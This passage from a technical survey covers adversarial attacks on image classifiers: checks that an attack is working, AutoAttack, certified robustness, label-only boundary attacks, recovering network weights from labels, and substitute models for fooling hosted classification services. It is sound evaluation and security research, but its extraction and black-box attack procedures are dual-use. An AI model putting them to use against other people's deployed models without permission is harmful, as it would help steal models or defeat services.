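- *More steps.* A search with many steps should fool at least as many images as a single FGSM step. If it fools fewer, it is probably stuck at a local peak of the loss, or its step size is too large. Doubling the number of steps should then make no difference. If success still rises, the search had not finished, and the earlier figure overstated the model's robustness.
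- *A larger budget.* Success should rise with ε. If it falls, the attack has a flaw.
- *An unlimited budget.* Success should reach 100%, because the search could turn the image into a real member of another class. For pixels between 0 and 1, ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing on those. Any accuracy above that level shows that the search is not working.
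- *Random sampling.* If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example that the gradient search missed, the search was stuck or had a misleading gradient.
- *Gradient-free search.* A search that uses only scores or labels has less information than one with gradients. If it succeeds more often, the model is probably masking its gradients.
- *Transferred examples.* Examples made on another model should fool the target less often than examples made on it directly. If they fool it more often, the boundary is close but the target's own gradients do not lead to it, which again points to masking.

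The last check could have shown that the direct attack on thermometer encoding was missing adversarial examples. In the designers' own tests, examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

Testers should compare searches image by image, because averages can hide a failure. Suppose a gradient search finds adversarial examples for 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free search finds them for 50. The gradient search has the higher success rate, as expected, but it still has a fault if 10 of those 50 are images it missed. The two searches together would then succeed on 70 images.

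Failing a check is strong evidence that the search is inadequate, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is adequate. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. The transfer check is easy to pass when the source model is a poor match for the target. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) tested defences with two existing black-box attacks, which made the defences look stronger than they were. They then trained a substitute to reproduce the target's logits on noisy copies of the test images, and examples made on this substitute fooled the target where the two earlier attacks had failed.

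Another useful test is to remove the part of the model that is supposed to make it robust, or to fix its random choices. If the search still fails, something else is probably causing the failure.

### AutoAttack

Running these checks well takes judgement, and Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could get poor results. In response, they built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

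The first attack is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. It runs for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss and exposes models that seemed robust only because the step size was badly chosen. It also suits randomised classifiers, because raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering confidence in the true class after the label has changed. An input that is only just misclassified may be classified correctly on the next random draw.

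The second runs APGD on a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − the largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 10 for the true class, 6 and 2, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 20 gives −80/160, which is again −0.5, so large logits cannot flatten this loss as they flatten cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a targeted form and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

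FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary instead of the highest loss within a fixed perturbation size. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point. It needs gradients of the logits but still works on some models that mask the gradient of the loss. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, and stops after 5,000 queries. It can find adversarial examples for models whose gradients are useless to the other three attacks.

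Croce and Hein's results for four networks show how differently the attacks can perform. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy in training, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
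| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the first network, the three gradient attacks nearly agree and Square Attack does worse, as expected for a model with sound gradients. On the second, testing with only cross-entropy would have given 89% robust accuracy, although the network has none. The third keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output discontinuous. FAB fooled no extra images there, while Square Attack did better than all the gradient methods. Square Attack also narrowly beat them on the MNIST network, which suggests some gradient masking even in a model whose robustness is largely real.

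AutoAttack was run on 49 networks with no random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, and stronger attacks have since lowered some of its estimates. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack but ranks them by a lower robust accuracy if another attack has found one. More restarts, mostly of Square Attack, reduced the k-winners-take-all network's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Another network, built on top of an existing robust one, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added examples transferred from the original. MeanSparse, which adds a new operation to trained networks, had the highest robust accuracy of any entry under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but APGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%.

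### Proving that the boundary is at least a certain distance away

These attacks can only lower the upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some radius, called a certified radius. The true distance then lies between the certified radius and the size of the smallest successful change the attacks have found.

Randomised smoothing gives such a proof for almost any classifier, at the price of changing it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved the best possible radius for this procedure in ℓ2. If the winning class has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up p₂, the radius is

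R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, the simpler expression σΦ⁻¹(p₁) is always safe to use.

The linear classifier shows where the formula comes from. At (2, 1), the boundary is 1.6 away in ℓ2. Noise with σ = 1 crosses it only when its component towards the boundary exceeds 1.6, so the original class wins with probability Φ(1.6) = 0.945. Applying σΦ⁻¹ to this probability gives back 1.6 exactly. No other boundary with the same p₁ comes closer than a flat one, so nobody can improve on the formula without knowing more about the classifier.

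A tester has to estimate p₁ by sampling. Suppose 9,452 of 10,000 noisy copies of (2, 1) keep the original class. With 99.9% confidence, p₁ is then at least about 0.938, which gives a certified radius of 1.54. The crossing that PGD led to earlier, at (0.86, −0.14), is 1.62 from (2, 1). The true distance to the boundary is therefore at most 1.62 and, with 99.9% confidence, at least 1.54. More samples would raise the lower bound towards 1.6, and a search designed for ℓ2 would reduce the upper bound.

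For this example, smoothing leaves the boundary unchanged, because noise added to a point on a straight line is equally likely to move it to either side. Smoothing does move a neural network's boundary, and the certificate applies only to the smoothed version, so the tester has to attack the smoothed classifier too to get a valid bracket. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples on CIFAR-10, again with 99.9% confidence. Even if every sample agrees, those settings cannot certify a radius above about 0.80. Increasing σ raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

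Formal verification works on the original network and gives a deterministic guarantee. It computes a lower bound on the margin between the true class and the other classes over all allowed changes to the input. If the bound is positive, none of those changes produces an adversarial example.

For the earlier parabola f(x) = 4 − 5x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂², starting from (0, 0) with ε = 0.5, the simplest method bounds each term separately. The two linear terms are at least −2.5 each and the squared term is at least 0, so f is at least −1, which doesn't rule out a boundary within ε. The bound is loose because it uses x₂ = 0.5 in one term and x₂ = 0 in another. Splitting the range of x₂ at 0, 0.25 and 0.375 and bounding f on each piece gives lower bounds of 1.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.41. All are positive, so the boundary is more than 0.5 away in ℓ∞. DeepFool found an adversarial example at (0.68, 0.26), so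 the distance is at most 0.68. The true distance is 0.675.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, follows the same plan with better bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it bounds the network from below with a linear function and splits the region whenever the result is inconclusive, handling tens of thousands of pieces at once. The number of pieces can still become unmanageable. Finding the exact distance is NP-hard, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) stops verification after 1,000 seconds on one of its networks. If verification runs out of time on an image and the attack also fails, the image remains undecided.

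Certified accuracy is the proportion of test images with a proof of robustness, and the true robust accuracy lies between this and the accuracy under attack. The gap can be very small. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested 200 CIFAR-10 images on a network trained to be easy to verify. At ε = 1/255, a new verifier proved 50% of the images robust and 51% were still classified correctly under PGD, so only two images were undecided. At 2/255, both figures were 39.5%. But the network classified only 54% of the unaltered images correctly, and the new verifier took about five minutes per image. More generally, Carlini and colleagues note that a proof for each test image implies nothing about images outside the test set.

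### Robust and certified accuracy in 2026

The best network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey of certified methods, still listed this as the state of the art in October 2026. For CIFAR-100, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66%.

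Further progress by the same route would probably take far more computation. The CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ operations. Its designers' scaling law levels off near 90% accuracy under attack, and getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations. They also showed attacked images to people and estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of them. Some apparent errors at this perturbation size are therefore not adversarial examples, because the true class has changed.

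Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy under attack. The leading methods limit how fast a network's scores can change, which is called a Lipschitz bound. If the margin between two logits is 8 and cannot change by more than 5 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 1.6 away, and no sampling or splitting is necessary. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks of this kind at every ℓ2 radius it tests except the largest, 108/255, or about 0.42. At that radius an earlier network does best, with 49.0% certified accuracy, but its accuracy on clean images is only 71.6%. For comparison, the best network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 kept 72.91% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

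For ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, compared with 32.64% under AutoAttack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) identifies Lipschitz-based methods as the clear current leaders at this perturbation size. The small network's robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points, but it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leading network's 73.71% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

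## Tracing the boundary from output labels alone

A search that uses only labels needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. It can locate the boundary only by finding two inputs that the classifier labels differently.

### Locating one point on the boundary

The binary search described earlier, which repeatedly halves the line between an image and its adversarial example, needs only labels. It works between any two inputs that the model puts in different classes. On a segment of length 10, ten queries narrow the crossing down to an interval of length 10/1,024, or just under 0.01. The number of queries depends on the length of the segment and the precision wanted, not on the number of pixels.

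A line between two inputs with different labels may cross the boundary several times, but the search finds only one of the crossings. If two inputs have the same label, their labels alone don't show whether the line between them crosses the boundary.

The tester starts with an input that the classifier labels differently from the original image, however far apart the two are. Random noise usually works for an untargeted search, and any image of the chosen class works for a targeted one.

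### Estimating the normal

One crossing does not show which way the boundary runs. For that the tester needs the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate it by querying B random points at a small distance δ around a boundary point x:

v = (1/B) × the sum of φ(x + δu_b) · u_b over all B probes

Each u_b is a random direction of length 1. The factor φ is +1 if the probe has the wrong label and −1 if it has the original one. The −1 reverses the direction of any probe that keeps the original label, so on a flat boundary every term in the sum points towards the wrong class. The components along the boundary are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel on average and leave only the component normal to the boundary.

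The cancellation is slow when there are many dimensions. For a perfectly flat boundary, the cosine of the angle between v and the true normal is about 1/√(1 + πd/2B), where d is the number of dimensions and B is the number of probes. HopSkipJump begins with 100 probes, which gives a cosine of only about 0.14 on a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072). A cosine of 0.9 would take about 20,000 probes. Still, 0.14 is roughly eight times the typical figure for a single random direction, which is enough to make progress, and HopSkipJump uses more probes in later rounds.

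Binary search stops slightly to one side of the boundary, so if the probe distance δ is too small, nearly all the probes get the same label. If δ is too large, the boundary may bend within that distance. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from the original image divided by d. They also subtract the average of φ from each label, which reduces the noise when one label is more common than the other.

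### Sliding towards the original image

HopSkipJump then moves from the boundary point along the estimated normal, further into the wrong class. In round t, the step size starts at the current distance from the original image divided by √t, and the method halves it as needed until the new point is misclassified. A binary search between that point and the original image then finds a new boundary point, usually closer to the original.

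The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2 shows the effect. Suppose the original input is (2, 1) and the search starts from (−2, 1), on the other side of the boundary. Binary search between them finds the boundary point (−0.67, 1), which is 2.67 from the original. A step of 2.67 from there along the normal direction (−0.6, −0.8) leads to (−2.27, −1.13). The line from that point back to (2, 1) crosses the boundary at (0.4, 0.2), which is 1.79 from the original. Two more rounds reduce the distance to 1.66 and then 1.62, close to the true minimum of 1.6.

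These figures assume that the normal to the boundary is known exactly. Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, the search converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. A curved boundary may have several such points, and the search can end at one that is not the nearest to the image.

### Comparison with Boundary Attack

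*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first label-only search to work on large image classifiers. The attack takes a random walk along the boundary. At each step it tries a random move that keeps the distance from the original image constant. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small step towards the original, and it keeps the new point only if the label is wrong there too.

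Boundary Attack discards any move that restores the original label, whereas HopSkipJump uses the labels on both sides of the boundary to estimate its normal. Chen and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of queries. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance between the adversarial and original images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Network and goal | Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
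|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
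| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples closer to the original images with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On MNIST, the two methods had nearly the same results by 20,000 queries. Targeted search on ImageNet was much harder, and HopSkipJump still had not matched gradient methods after 25,000 queries. More recent methods need fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024), which chooses between pairs of search directions by testing both at a well-chosen distance, reports significantly better results than four leading label-only methods on six image classifiers.

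With enough queries, an attack that sees only output labels can get about as close to the boundary as one that uses gradients. On an ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues found that Boundary Attack changed images less than Carlini and Wagner's method did, and slightly more than DeepFool did. But Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients. When they ran Boundary Attack ten times on one image, each run ended at one of two quite different changes of similar size, so even a converged search can miss other nearby parts of the boundary.

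Brendel and colleagues also tried Boundary Attack on networks trained by defensive distillation, a defence that masks gradients by making the softmax extremely confident. FGSM failed on these networks, but Boundary Attack still found small adversarial changes. On CIFAR-10, the median squared change was about twice that for an ordinary network. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, HopSkipJump fooled the model on 11.0% of images at ε = 0.3 with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for a gradient search similar to PGD. This agrees with Square Attack's results on the same kind of network, which also hinted at gradient masking.

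All these methods send many similar queries from close to the boundary, which an operator can detect. Chen and colleagues also point out that a model could return "unknown" whenever its confidence is low, which would hide the boundary between two classes inside a wide strip of "unknown" answers.

### The measured shape of the boundary

Boundary Attack roughly tests whether the boundary is flat on the scale of its sideways moves. If it is, about half of those moves should produce inputs that still get the wrong label. When the share is much lower, the method shortens its moves.

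Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the boundary's shape directly. With full access to two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they used second derivatives to compute the curvature at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. A surface with curvature κ in some direction departs from its tangent plane by about κt²/2 after a distance t in that direction. The boundary was nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few.

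The boundary curved along many of the same directions from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues estimated these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved strongly along them near images they had not used. They then measured how much of a given change lay within the subspace spanned by the 200 most important shared directions, out of 3,072. The part inside this subspace had 25% of the full length for random changes, as chance would predict, and 60–64% for adversarial changes. Random noise confined to the subspace also changed the predicted label more often than noise that avoided it.

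This pattern helps explain why the normal estimate works. For the parabola f(x) = 4 − 5x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂², the tangent at the boundary point (0.675, 0.25) is vertical and the curvature is 4. A move of 0.1 along the tangent leaves a gap of 0.02 between the tangent and the boundary, a fifth of the length of the move. A move of 0.01 leaves a gap of 0.0002, a fiftieth of its length. A probe gets a misleading label only when it lies between the boundary and the tangent plane, so shorter probes get misleading labels less often.

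In many dimensions most random probes run almost parallel to the boundary, so even a small gap can matter. Chen and colleagues proved that the cosine between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where S is the margin by which the wrong class leads and L limits how fast the gradient of S can change. On a flat boundary with a constant gradient, L is zero and the average estimate is exact for any δ. Otherwise δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. The bound assumes the worst curvature in every direction, but a random probe spreads its length over all of them. If 200 of 3,072 directions had a curvature of 4 and the rest were flat, a typical probe would meet an average curvature of only about 0.26.

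A flat model of the boundary works less well for other questions. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that such a model cannot fully explain why a single change can fool a network on most images. Its explanation depends on the directions in which the boundary curves. In theory, boundaries could also be far more curved than those Fawzi and colleagues measured. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that curvature can grow exponentially with a network's depth, though its analysis concerns networks with random weights.

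Fawzi and colleagues also asked whether each class occupies one region or many separate ones. In each of three settings, they tested 1,000 pairs of inputs to which an ImageNet network gave the same label, and they always found a path between the two inputs along which the label did not change. This was true even when one input was an adversarial example, which suggests that adversarial examples do not sit in isolated pockets. They checked only sampled points along each path, so a path could still cross a very thin strip of another class.

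### From a linear boundary to its weights

For a linear classifier, one point on the boundary and the normal there determine the whole boundary. A tester can measure the normal precisely by taking a small step from that point along one coordinate, then using binary search to find how far another coordinate must move to return to the boundary. The sizes of the two moves are inversely proportional to the coordinates' weights, so each search gives the ratio of two weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so this takes 3,071 binary searches, or about 61,000 queries at 20 per search.

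Lowd and Meek needed the weights to find the change to a spam message with the lowest total penalty. They set a fixed penalty for each unit of change in a feature and added up the penalties. When features are continuous, the lowest-penalty change that flips a linear classifier's label alters only one feature, the one with the largest weight relative to its penalty. If both coordinates of (2, 1) have the same penalty per unit, lowering x₂ by 2 has a lower total penalty than lowering x₁ by 8/3. Lowd and Meek also gave an algorithm for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, where binary search along a single feature is impossible.

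### Bends reveal individual neurons

A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, so its decision boundary is made of flat pieces. The boundary bends where a neuron switches on or off. Most switches leave the label unchanged, so a tester who sees only labels cannot detect them. But at a bend in the boundary, the tester knows that some neuron is switching.

A network with three hidden neurons shows what bends reveal:

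f(x) = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 1

The first two terms add up to |x₂|. Where x₁ is below 1, the boundary is a pair of horizontal lines, x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1. When x₁ passes 1, the third neuron switches on and the lines slope towards each other until they meet at (1.5, 0). The line through the bends at (1, 1) and (1, −1) is x₁ = 1, where this neuron switches. This line determines the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor.

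*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) turns this principle into a method for recovering whole networks. The tester follows the boundary until it bends, then measures the normals on both sides. The two flat pieces meet in a flat set with two dimensions fewer than the input space, which lies within the surface where the neuron switches. Bends from the same neuron fit into one such surface. This almost never happens with bends from different neurons, just as two lines in ordinary space rarely lie in the same plane, so the tester can group the bends by neuron.

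The surfaces of deeper neurons are bent in input space. Once the tester has recovered the first layer, they can pass the bend points through it. The second layer's surfaces are flat in the space of the first layer's outputs, so the same procedure works again.

The bends do not determine on which side of its surface a neuron is active. On the active side, changes in the neuron's value reach later layers, so later neurons tend to switch sooner. Carlini and colleagues walk along the boundary in both directions, check which direction reaches a bend caused by a later layer sooner, and take a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 starting points per neuron.

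They tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters, and recovered most neurons' weights to at least 18 bits of precision. They estimated that the earlier label-only method, which had been demonstrated on at most four neurons, would have taken time on the order of 2²⁵⁶. But their test was not a full recovery from labels, because they computed the normals from the network itself, treated the earlier layers as perfectly known, and left out the time needed to group about a million bends, which they estimated would take weeks.

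### Full recovery of trained networks

A neuron that never switches produces no bend. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that this undermines the claim that extraction takes polynomial time. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, but one that is always on affects every later layer, and in deep networks the number of queries needed to see it switch can grow exponentially with depth. They address this by recovering the neuron's combined effect with the next layer from the bends that the next layer's neurons produce. The copy then gives the same outputs as the original as long as the neuron stays on.

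Two papers from 2026 speed up other steps. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* speeds up the grouping of bends by several orders of magnitude and extends the method to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, by Ito, Miura and Todo, replaces the walks along the boundary with a calculation on normals the tester already has. The normal on a neuron's active side contains an extra component from that neuron's weights, so its alignment with those weights varies more across bends than that of the normal on the inactive side. With 50 bends per neuron, this calculation found the active side for 506 of 510 neurons in an MNIST network, compared with 337 for the walks.

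With this method, Ito and colleagues recovered trained deep networks from labels alone for the first time. An earlier label-only demonstration by Carlini and colleagues had used an artificial network whose structure made the problem easier. The trained networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and classified MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images. Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies matched the originals' labels on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, which doesn't measure agreement on real images.

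The smaller networks, with about 13,500 parameters, took 5.3 billion queries each, and the larger ones took about 106 billion. At 1,800 requests a minute, the limit Chen and colleagues reported for Google's image service in 2019, the queries for even one smaller network would take more than five years. A tester who only wants similar answers can train a substitute without matching the weights.

The method also assumes that the tester knows the number and size of the layers, and that the network is fully connected with ReLU units, accepts arbitrary real numbers as inputs, and computes with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels, which is too coarse for the tiny steps needed to measure a normal. Researchers are starting to relax some of the other assumptions, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic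 Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose architecture the tester does not know.

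## Training a substitute model from the target's answers

A tester who cannot compute a target's gradients can train a substitute model to imitate the target, then search for adversarial examples on the substitute. Training the substitute can take only a few thousand queries to the target, compared with the billions needed to recover even a small network's exact weights.

Earlier work, such as Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, relied on a separate dataset resembling the target's training data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that a tester could start with about 100 images, generate the rest of the substitute's training images, and use the target's answers as labels.

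### Jacobian-based augmentation

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect a small seed set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each one.
3. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled images.
4. For every image x in the set, make a new image x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x)). Here c is the class that the target chose for x, F_c is the substitute's probability for that class, and λ is the step size.
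5. Query the target for the labels of the new images, add them to the set, and return to step 3.

The derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel form a table called the Jacobian. Step 4 uses the signs in one row of this table, so the method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

In a small example, the target is the linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. It gives the seeds (2, 1) and (0, 0) different labels, and the substitute g(x) = x₁ − 1 fits both, although its normal is 53° away from the target's. A step of 1.5 from each seed towards the substitute's boundary changes only x₁, because g ignores x₂, and gives the new inputs (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0). The target puts both in the same class as (2, 1), but g puts (0.5, 1) in the other class. The line that separates the four labelled points by the widest margin is x₁ + x₂ = 0.75, and its normal is only 8° from the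 target's.

This example uses a negative λ. With a positive λ, each step raises the substitute's probability for the class the target assigned. The seeds then move away from the substitute's boundary, to (3.5, 1) and (−1.5, 0), where the target's labels already agree with g and so provide no corrections. Papernot and colleagues tried reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds, a substitute trained this way agreed with a neural network on 89.28% of MNIST test images, compared with 78.01% when the sign stayed fixed. They suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their legal range, but the reversal also sends some queries towards the boundary.

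Papernot and colleagues tried querying the target with Gaussian noise, but the substitutes trained on its answers failed to learn. They think this is because noise does not resemble the images the target was built for. Labels for inputs far from any digit give little information about the boundary between digits.

Adding noise to real images solves that problem, but random noise rarely moves an image across a decision boundary, so the label seldom changes. Noisy copies did work for Hashemi and colleagues, but they had the target's logits, which shift even when the label stays the same.

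### Attacks on hosted models

For their main test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network automatically and returned only labels. The network was 94.97% accurate, and they did not know its architecture or training method. They trained one substitute from 150 images in the MNIST test set and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. Both substitutes used six rounds of augmentation with λ = 0.1. They then used FGSM on each substitute to alter the 10,000 test images, with ε = 0.3.

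| Seeds | Substitute's accuracy before augmentation | After three rounds | After six rounds | Hosted model's errors on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 24.86% | 74.86% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 handwritten digits | 18.70% | 36.87% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The last column covers every altered image, including some that did not fool the substitute and the roughly 5% that the hosted model would have misclassified anyway, so it isn't strictly a transfer rate. The result also depends heavily on the budget. In a similar test on a network that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the error rate was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5.

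They used the same local network to test the settings. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the error rate at ε = 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%, but made little difference at ε = 0.5. They also compared nine substitute architectures at ε = 0.4. The substitute with the target's own architecture scored 75.74%, the five other convolutional networks between 61% and 66%, and the three networks without convolutional layers between 43% and 54%. They concluded that the choice of architecture had a limited effect, but this holds only among the five convolutional networks that differed from the target. A tester who knows that the inputs are images would choose a convolutional network anyway.

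The number of labelled images doubles in every round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds, and 150 seeds become 9,600. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling to augment only a fixed number of randomly chosen images. If a set of 100 seeds doubles for three rounds and then grows by 400 images a round, six rounds take 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries. Ten rounds take 3,600 instead of 102,400.

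They tried both versions on MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, each about 92% accurate, using neural networks and logistic regressions as substitutes. The table gives the hosted models' error rates on altered test images at ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
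| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with sampling and sign reversal | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Amazon's model was a logistic regression. FGSM defeats linear classifiers like this one most easily, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work against a stronger target. Papernot and colleagues attacked only models they had created on their own accounts, and reported the results to all three companies.

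A substitute also has usable gradients when the target masks its own. Papernot and colleagues trained one network on weak FGSM examples. A direct FGSM attack on that network succeeded for 10.12% of images, while examples made with a substitute succeeded for 38.54%.

### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two goals, accuracy and fidelity, and the distinction helps to explain how a substitute with 67% accuracy could cause errors on 79% of images. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong, so a faithful copy has to reproduce the target's mistakes. If the target and the copy are each 90% accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 80%, when they never err on the same input, to 100%. *I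 Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) lists the success of transferred adversarial examples as a third common measure.

A substitute's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the target, matters more for transfer than its accuracy, because the tester wants the two models to make the same mistakes. In Papernot and colleagues' experiments on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

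A substitute needs to agree with its target on altered images, where agreement can be far lower than on ordinary ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a Fashion-MNIST classifier on its own training images, using its answers as labels. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples made against the target and 60.2% of random noise images. They differed from the target only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Matching these too raised agreement on adversarial examples only to 73.6%, because small differences in GPU arithmetic still changed the course of training.

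Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, reran Papernot and colleagues' method with 102,400 label-only queries per target. Their version changes inputs in steps that increase the substitute's loss, which lowers the probability the substitute gives the target's label. They compared it with a variant that takes several steps towards a randomly chosen class, and with a baseline that shifts each colour channel up or down without using gradients. The last two columns show how often examples made on the substitute, with ε = 64/255 (about 0.25), changed the target's label or produced a chosen label.

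| Dataset | Method | Fidelity on test images | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Jacobian step | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| | Random target class | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| | Colour shift | 83.4% | 25.2% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Jacobian step | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| | Random target class | 80.7% | 85.5% | 53.7% |
| | Colour shift | 72.8% | 63.5% | 12.1% |
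| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian step | 24.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% |
| | Random target class | 24.9% | 50.5% | 4.7% |
| | Colour shift | 30.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% |

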